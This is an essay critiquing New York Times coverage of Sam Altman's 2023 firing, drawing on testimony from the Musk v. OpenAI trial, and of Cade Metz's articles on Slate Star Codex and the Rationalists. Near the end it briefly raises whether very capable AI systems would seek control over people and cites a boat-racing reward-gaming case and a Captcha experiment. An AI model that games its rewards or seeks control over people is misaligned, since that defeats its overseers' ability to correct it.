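These articles give two explanations for Altman's firing that the reporters rarely distinguish. One is that directors who feared AI removed him because he was selling it too fast. The other is that they removed him because they no longer believed what he told them. Under the first explanation, the board would also have fired an honest chief executive who moved as fast as Altman, but under the second it would have kept him.

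The December article begins with the second explanation, since its opening scene says the directors believed that Altman had been dishonest. A few paragraphs later the reporters switch to the first. The firing becomes the culmination of years of tension between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw in it a "profit and prestige bonanza". Yet most of the incidents that follow are about candour and control: the phone calls about Toner, plans for a chip company that Altman allegedly hadn't fully shared with the board, his alleged bad-mouthing of the directors to executives. Sutskever also resented the promotion of another researcher to his own level. (Two people said that he then threatened to quit. His lawyer called this "categorically false".)

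Fear of AI was also a poor way to tell the two camps apart. Metz had written on 18 November that such fears were a fundamental part of OpenAI's culture, and that its founders, who included Altman, thought they were the right people to build the technology because they understood the risks.

Emmett Shear, whom the board named interim chief executive on 19 November, rejected the safety explanation. He posted that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was completely different. Shear was known for wanting AI developed slowly and safely, so he had no obvious motive to play the subject down. But he was new to the job, didn't say what the real reasoning was, and denied only a specific disagreement. At a staff meeting the day after the firing, Sutskever had said the removal was needed to ensure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits everyone.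 Platformer reports that some employees took this as a hint about how fast OpenAI was developing AI.

Still, readers needed Shear's denial, which neither the 21 November article nor the December reconstruction mentions. The December article describes him as outspoken about developing AI slowly and safely. Without the denial, that description makes fear of AI look like a stronger explanation for Altman's firing than it was.

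The Times was at least closer to the truth than some of its competitors. Reuters had suggested that Q*, a research advance that could apparently do basic maths, might have contributed to Sam Altman's firing, but Columbia Journalism Review noted that several sources later cast doubt on the idea.

### What the witnesses said under oath

The sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, filed against the company in 2024 over its change from a nonprofit into a business. Sutskever gave a deposition on 1 October 2025, and the trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late. That ended the case before jurors could weigh its merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained, so no court has decided whether Altman lied to his board.

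The trial also shaped what witnesses said. Musk's lawyers wanted to make Altman look dishonest, and, according to SecurityWeek, the judge had warned them that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Witnesses would probably have said more about safety if the lawyers had been free to ask more about it.

Even so, the testimony gives much more reason to distrust Altman than to trust him. Toner testified that no single incident had caused the firing and that the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). McCauley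 testified to "buckets of concerns", including lies and complaints from senior staff (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

The Times's coverage was weakest on Sutskever. Its 21 November article presented him as having changed sides, saying he had taken part in talks about removing Toner, then "did the unexpected" and joined the directors who wanted Altman out. But Toner testified that the move against Altman started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, though he wouldn't call it planning because it hadn't seemed feasible. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those directors, in a form that would disappear, because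 he feared leaks.

The article had a basis, though. Sutskever also testified that he had supported removing Toner at least at one point, and that he had thought her paper close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish. Al-Sibai's *Trial by Fire* summarises a book that says the other directors worried at first that he might be a spy testing their loyalty. His vote may well have astonished the people who spoke to the Times, but Metz and his colleagues reported that astonishment as though it described Sutskever himself. By December they had improved the chronology, writing that Sutskever and the others had been "whispering behind [Altman's] back for months", but they still didn't have the memo.

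Sutskever's deposition also shows why the quarrel over board seats mattered, something the Times missed. He said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a run of departures brought this about. Four votes are a majority on a board of six but not on the board of nine that OpenAI had at the start of 2023. The vacancies made the firing possible, and filling any of them with a friend of Altman's could have made it impossible again.

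Mira Murati's role also looks different now. The board made Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, interim chief executive for two days before it turned to Shear. In the December reconstruction, Microsoft's chief executive phones her to ask what Altman has done, and she doesn't have answers. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo had come from her. Toner said the board's conversations with Murati had been a significant factor in its decision, and complained that she had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realising "that she was the wind". Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reports this alongside Murati's public support for Altman that same weekend. Isaac, Mickle and Metz had reported her role in the Times long before the trial, in *Key OpenAI Executive Played a Pivotal Role in Sam Altman's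 Ouster* (7 March 2024).

Murati said that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The memo is also weaker evidence of lying than its length suggests, because Sutskever admitted that he had believed what Murati told him without checking it with the other people involved. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His testimony is therefore very good evidence of what the board believed about Altman, but much weaker evidence that the board was right.

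Another claim in the 21 November article is still disputed. Citing three people familiar with the matter, the Times reported that a senior scientist who left in 2021 to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. Anthropic said there had been "no attempt to 'oust' Sam Altman" when its founders left. The deposition slightly supports Anthropic's denial. Sutskever's memo described Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive, as wanting to run all of OpenAI's research and have *Brockman* fired, and it faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those terms. Sutskever said he didn't know the terms precisely, and a demand to fire Brockman doesn't rule out a separate move against Altman. I think the Times's account is possible but unproven. A careful reader of the article would have reached roughly the same view, since the reporters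 printed the denial in full.

### Where safety came in

Safety came up at the trial mostly as something Altman had allegedly been dishonest about. Murati testified that he told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. She checked with Kwon, whose account didn't match Altman's, and then made sure the model went through the review. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when asked whether Altman had told her the truth. But she described her criticism of him as "completely management related".

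In a second incident, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the model was not a huge risk in itself but that the company needed to set strong precedents before its systems became more powerful. TechCrunch counts the release among the red flags that led to the firing.

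Both incidents show how the two explanations connect. OpenAI's directors relied on Altman to tell them what the company was building and whether anyone had tested it, and they thought the answers would soon matter much more. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi".

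Reuters also reported that Sutskever confirmed the directors had discussed a merger after the firing in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, and recalled that the others were much more supportive, though the talks were very brief. The December reconstruction unfortunately doesn't mention these talks. They are some of the better evidence for the Times's own view that the board cared about more than Altman's behavior, because directors who would consider handing the company to a more cautious rival were plainly thinking about who should control the technology.

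So the fear was real, but it better explains why the directors took Altman's alleged dishonesty so seriously than why they fired him. Later events fit Metz's broader account of a conflict between safety and commerce at OpenAI. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team working on how to control very capable AI, quit and said that management had not given the team the resources it was promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team, as Fortune (2024) reported.

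### The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 27 December 2023, eighteen days after the reconstruction, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. It accused them of using millions of its articles to train their systems without permission. The companies say such training is fair use, which American copyright law allows. Metz has since been reporting on a company his employer is suing, and anyone who dislikes his coverage of OpenAI can easily point to the lawsuit as a motive for it.

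The Times had been negotiating with both companies since April 2023, and its two long articles on the board crisis didn't mention this, though they probably should have. Still, the articles' errors show little sign of hostility to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because they all helped him. The articles made it seem that his main accuser had turned against him late, and they missed both the 52-page memo and Murati's part in it.

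After the suit, Metz wrote about the subject in dispute. In *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I.* (6 April 2024), he, Cecilia Kang, Sheera Frenkel, Stuart A. Thompson and Nico Grant reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, although some employees had discussed whether this broke YouTube's rules. The article disclosed the lawsuit and gave the companies' fair-use defence. It was equally critical of Google and Meta, which The Times had not sued. Google had also transcribed YouTube videos, and managers at Meta had discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to get its books.

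Metz's reporting overlapped most closely with the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI in his coverage of Suchir Balaji, who had helped gather training data during nearly four years at the company. *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law* (23 October 2024) introduced Balaji to the public and reported his view that this use of data was illegal and harmful to the internet. Metz again disclosed the suit and included OpenAI's reply. On 18 November, less than four weeks after the article appeared, the Times's lawyers named Balaji in a court filing as someone with documents relevant to their case. He died later that month, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide.

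That sequence is uncomfortable, even with a disclosure line. But Balaji's complaint was newsworthy regardless of who published it, and nobody has shown that the lawsuit changed what Metz chose to report or how he reported it.

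## The articles on Slate Star Codex and the Rationalists, 2021 and 2025

Well before the Times sued OpenAI, readers of Slate Star Codex accused the paper of covering technology with a grudge. Their main evidence was Metz's February 2021 article about the blog, its author Scott Alexander and the Rationalists who read it. Three years later, the article still affected Metz's dealings with that community. When Zack M. Davis, the blogger who later questioned Metz about faith, told friends he had met him, some replied that talking to journalists made sense but "don't talk to Cade Metz specifically".

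### How the blog disappeared

Alexander (2020) wrote that when Metz was making inquiries in June 2020, he described a mostly positive piece about the blog as an interesting gathering place for people in tech that had been ahead of the curve on parts of the coronavirus pandemic. Metz's messages to other people around the blog focused more on its influence. According to Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* (2020), Metz called it a "hugely influential voice" that reached important figures in Silicon Valley. Lewis-Kraus thought the words were neutral but noted that the blog's supporters found them ominous.

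Metz also told Alexander that he had discovered his full name and would print it. "Scott Alexander" is the blogger's real first and middle name, and he had left off his surname since he began blogging in college. On 23 June Alexander took down all 1,557 posts and put up a notice explaining why, which 513,000 people read. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was upset by the news, and wrote in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that he had known and trusted Metz from Metz's reporting on quantum computing. More than 7,500 people signed a petition, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, asking the Times not to reveal the name. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Paul Graham signed early.

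Alexander then quit his job at a psychiatric clinic, set up his own practice, and in January 2021 returned under his full name, Scott Siskind, with a new blog called Astral Codex Ten. His first post there, *Still Alive*, ruefully lists what he had lost through the protest. Trolls had posted his name everywhere, though he had wanted to protect his anonymity, and he had left a job he wanted to keep in order to spare his employer the fallout. Metz's article, *Silicon Valley's Safe Space*, came out about three weeks later, on 13 February.

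### What Metz wrote about the blog and AI

Metz called Slate Star Codex "the epicenter of a community called the Rationalists" and "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". He described its style as erudite, funny, strange and "astoundingly verbose". He quoted the economist David Friedman, a regular commenter, who valued the blog as a place for civil conversation among people of very different politics. Metz began the next paragraph by writing that the voices "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists".

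Metz reported that the Rationalists believed AI could eventually destroy the world, and that leading investors and company founders read the blog. Sam Altman had praised it as essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Metz also wrote that Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, shared the Rationalists' belief that AI could turn against humanity, and therefore felt they were among the few people prepared to build it safely.

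In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) objected that this last passage makes a concern for safety sound vaguely sinister. He would have presented the founders as voices of caution amid a mad rush to invest. But his version leaves out how odd it was that people who feared the technology founded DeepMind to build it. Metz's sentence briefly explains that decision and is probably the most useful thing about AI in the article.

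Aaronson has a stronger case about Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Metz called a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher". Yudkowsky lacks conventional credentials, but Metz didn't mention that Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who sat on the 2017 Asilomar panel, credits him with a central role in the AI safety movement. Readers would conclude, as they might have after Oren Etzioni's speech in the 2018 feud article, that all serious scientists dismissed these ideas.

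Metz also left out the pandemic, though he had told Aaronson in June that the Rationalists' early warnings about the virus were part of why he wanted to write the story. Readers deciding whether to take the group's warnings about AI seriously would want to know how its earlier warnings turned out, even though being right about a virus that was already spreading is only modest evidence of good judgment about AI that didn't exist.

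Matthew Yglesias, a political writer and a co-founder of Vox, thought Metz had missed the ideas almost entirely. In the Slow Boring article *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, he complained that effective altruism got one passing description, as an effort to remake charity by calculating how many people a donation would help. He explained some of the reasoning Metz left out. If human extinction is overwhelmingly bad, it matters a great deal whether its probability is 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent, even though both sound negligible. Yglesias doesn't find such calculations very enlightening, but without them it is hard to see why sensible people were funding AI safety research in 2021, when the systems they worried about were still so limited.

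### The surname

Alexander's *Statement on New York Times Article* gives two reasons why he wanted his name kept out of the article. He worried that patients who could read their psychiatrist's daily thoughts would have too personal a relationship with him, which psychiatrists generally think interferes with care. He also feared for his safety because he had heard of strangers stalking well-known bloggers.

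Davis asked Metz about this on 16 March 2024 and published the conversation as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Metz replied that Alexander was influential and therefore worth writing about, and that the Times withholds facts about such a person only for a really good reason, such as the person being in a war zone. He called the ethics of psychiatry Alexander's issue, "not mine", and added that he had worked out Alexander's real name in less than five minutes.

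The five minutes matter less than Metz thought, because he started from the blog and looked for who wrote it, while a patient would start from the doctor's name. In June 2020 a patient who searched for Dr Siskind might not have found Slate Star Codex, but after a profile in The New York Times almost anyone would. The paper had also been more flexible with other people. Earlier in 2020 it had profiled the hosts of the podcast Chapo Trap House and let one of them appear under his professional pseudonym, Virgil Texas.

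Metz showed that the blog mattered, pointing out to Davis that OpenAI's published reply to Elon Musk's lawsuit mentions it. That is a reason to write about Alexander's ideas, but readers could have judged those without his surname. Alexander had the stronger argument, although he had already published his surname himself by the time the article appeared.

### Charles Murray

The most criticised passage in the article is two sentences long. Metz wrote that in one post Alexander "aligned himself with Charles Murray", who had proposed a link between race and IQ in *The Bell Curve*. Metz added that in another post Alexander had pointed out that Murray believes Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

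In the first post, which was about poverty, Alexander doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver in Kentucky could be taught to code, named Murray as a public figure who shared his doubt, and endorsed Murray's solution, a guaranteed basic income. Alexander says the Times used his agreement with Murray about poverty to imply that they agreed on another subject. Yglesias, Aaronson and Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* all read the passage the same way.

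Alexander understates the connection when he sums up the shared view as "poverty was bad". His post was partly about how far heredity explains differences between social classes, and he and Murray both thought it explained some but not all of them. Aaronson describes the position as "hereditarian leftism". That is closer to the themes of *The Bell Curve* than a plain argument for basic income would be, but it is not about race, which is the subject of Metz's sentence.

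"It's also true that what I wrote was true," Metz told Davis. He said that Alexander and his community often discussed race and intelligence, directly or indirectly, and that a lot of reporting left out of the story supported what he wrote. That may well be so, but readers can't weigh reporting they never see. If Alexander often discussed the subject, Metz should have quoted him doing it.

Yglesias thought material would have been easy to find. He cited a post in which Alexander made the very generous assumption that the Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter would stop all police killings of unarmed Black people for 20 years, saving 2,000 lives. Divided among five million participants, that was as much good as each could do by giving a dollar to a malaria charity. Many people would find that comparison offensive, and Metz could have quoted it fairly. But it is about what protest achieves,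 not anyone's intelligence, so it doesn't supply the evidence missing from Metz's case either.

Alexander had a similar complaint about how Metz presented his comments on feminism. Metz wrote that Alexander had described some feminists as something close to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander replied that he had meant a specific group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that by 2017 he had crossed the line out and asked people to stop quoting it out of context. A reporter can quote a line its author regrets, but should also mention that the author crossed it out.

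### The road to extremism

Aaronson thought the article's underlying thesis was that Rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. Metz had discussed that idea with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who read the blog and considered herself a Rationalist. In the article, he wrote that she felt "discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair" and wanted him to "somehow prove statistically which side was right".

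When Davis asked Piper what she had said, she told him that she wasn't a fan of journalism that finds one person on each side and stops there, because reporters have a duty to work out what is true. She and Metz had been discussing whether Slate Star Codex drew readers into right-wing extremism, and she had suggested ways to check, such as the blog's annual reader survey and traffic to right-wing sites. Metz answered that he had gone over everything with her by phone before publication and that she objected only afterwards.

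Both of them may be right about the phone call. But Metz's paraphrase omits the claim Piper wanted him to test, which makes her request sound absurd, as though she expected statistics to settle a clash of values. Her question was at least partly factual. About 7,000 people took the survey each year and answered more than 70 questions. Because readers chose whether to take part, their answers couldn't have proved that the blog never pushed anybody to the right, but they could have shown roughly how common far-right views were among them.

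Aaronson had also told Metz that Alexander, by treating right-wing arguments with respect, had talked some readers out of voting for Donald Trump. In Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, the economist Noah Smith pointed out that after a decade of Slate Star Codex, tech leaders had backed the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Trump from their platforms. That was a good answer in February 2021. It looks weaker now that several of the industry's best-known figures have supported Trump in 2024, but nobody has traced their change of mind to Slate Star Codex, and Alexander says he voted for Biden.

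Aaronson was too generous when he conceded that the article made no false statements and faulted it only for insinuation. Metz noted a resemblance between one of Alexander's posts and a memo by James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired in 2017, and wrote that Damore had attributed the shortage of women in technical jobs to biological differences, "not anything else". Reason points out that Damore had hedged with phrases such as "may in part explain". People can reasonably dislike the memo, but Metz got its argument wrong, which made Alexander's post look more extreme by association.

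### Revenge or habit

Alexander believed the article was punishment for embarrassing the Times. He wrote that people "in the know" had warned him the paper would retaliate by publishing something as negative as possible once it had an excuse. He suspected that Metz hadn't wanted to write the article, and asked his readers not to cause Metz trouble. Three weeks earlier, in *Still Alive*, he had guessed that the Times simply wanted to write a fairly boring article and had a guideline about names.

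Few outsiders accepted the revenge theory, and even some who disliked the article doubted it. Yglesias called the piece terrible but thought Alexander's view of it too conspiratorial. The journalist Elizabeth Spiers, who defended the Times, said that its reporters "are not thinking about Scott or the site at all" and have half a dozen other stories to finish. Her point fits June 2020 better than February 2021. By February, Alexander's readers had bombarded Metz with complaints, which gave him good reason to think about Alexander and the site and a possible motive for revenge, but there is no evidence that he acted on it.

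Lyons (2021) also praised the article in a short notice for The Verge, *Go read this New York Times report on SlateStarCodex and Silicon Valley tech leaders*, calling it "a compelling look" at how many people in the industry think. Metz told Davis that he had tried really hard to give an accurate view of a difficult subject, "and I feel like I succeeded".

Tanner Greer, who had helped organise the petition, offered a better explanation than revenge in *The Framers and the Framed*, published on The Scholar's Stage. Journalists have to reduce a community of thousands to one story, he argued, and a reporter in a hurry will see what he expects to see. Greer added that the Times makes this worse by choosing its narratives in advance. His evidence was a former editor's memories of the paper, which don't show that anybody told Metz what to find.

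Metz's earlier work supports the first half of Greer's argument, whether or not the second half is true. In 2018 he had presented a disagreement about superintelligence as a feud between two billionaires, and *Genius Makers* often treated belief in AGI as a character trait. His 2021 article took much the same approach to a community, describing who its members knew and what they sounded like but giving little space to why they believed what they did. He could have written it that way without a grudge or an order from an editor.

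### The "techno-religion"

On 4 August 2025 Metz returned to the Rationalists with *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*. The article is set at Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California, where the Rationalists hold conferences and celebrate the Secular Solstice, a winter gathering for people who mostly don't believe in God. Metz was also working on a book. In an email that month, which Davis published in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, Davis described the book's subject as an internet ideology that had been "a driving force in the shadows" behind the people making DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

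There is good evidence for that influence. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) reports that effective altruism spread the same brand of AI safety that had been part of OpenAI from the beginning. She adds that this outlook played a critical role in the split that produced Anthropic, whose founders took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation much more seriously than Altman did. Metz was right that a newspaper should explain this influence to readers who had never heard of the Rationalists.

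For outside views, Metz went to a theologian, a chaplain and an anthropologist. They are sensible people to ask whether a solstice gathering resembles a church service, but none of them has special knowledge of whether AI is dangerous. One commenter on Davis's transcript complained that the article was full of religious phrases that didn't apply.

Metz had written that the Rationalists had "near-religious concerns about A.I." and that, whether they were right or wrong, "the tech industry is reckoning with their beliefs". Davis, who published his August 2025 interview with Metz as ZMD, told him that the sentence would have been perfectly informative without "near-religious". Metz replied that people in the community used the same language about themselves, or stronger. He also worried that laypeople would take the claim that AI might destroy humanity at face value, when nobody could say clearly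 how today's technology would get that far.

Neither reply really justifies the adjective. Someone who calls the Solstice religious is describing songs and company, and may still hold an opinion about AI for ordinary reasons. If readers need to know that the route from today's chatbots to catastrophe is unclear, Metz could have told them so, as he told Davis.

Another commenter defended the phrase on different grounds, arguing that most Times readers don't consider religion foolish. To them, "near-religious" might only suggest a concern about the end of the world that makes heavy moral demands and binds people together, which would be a fair description of many Rationalists. But in his audio commentary on the same article, Metz called the case for imminent human-level AI "an argument based on faith", which makes the generous reading hard to defend.

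Scholars have applied the religious comparison more evenly. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up share one futuristic faith and are engaged in a "clash of eschatologies", a conflict between rival accounts of how the world ends. If Torres is right, calling one side "religious" gives readers no reason to doubt it more than the other. Davis complained mainly that Metz had used the word for one side of a debate in which informed people disagree. "I'm pointing out a key part of the debate," Metz said.

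### Influence and truth

When Davis objected that Geoffrey Hinton had come to fear AI without the Rationalists' help, Metz replied that people need to know about the Rationalists too, because they had "driven a lot of what is happening here". That is true and relevant to what readers should believe, though less relevant than the article's title suggests.

If 100 people at AI companies say they fear extinction, but most of them read the same essays when they were young and went on to work for organisations with the same funders, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 100 people who reached the conclusion separately. A reporter who traces where a belief came from helps readers judge how much weight to give it. Hinton's warning carries more weight because he didn't get it from the Rationalists. Agreement among sceptics is also weaker evidence where they share an employer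 or a financial interest in selling AI.

But the discount applies only to the number of people who agree. Nothing about Lighthaven makes the original argument stronger or weaker. Whether a very capable system would seek control over people depends on how such systems learn and what they do in tests, and Metz had reported some of that evidence himself, from the boat-racing game and the Captcha experiment.

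Davis emailed Metz about this problem on 20 August. He thought he had failed to explain the ideas in Yudkowsky's essays, especially about reasoning with probabilities, and wanted to try again because he thought they mattered to the book. He had a point, even if the ideas are wrong. Some of the people who founded and funded the AI companies were persuaded by arguments, so a history of the Rationalists' influence has to explain those arguments and why clever people found them convincing.
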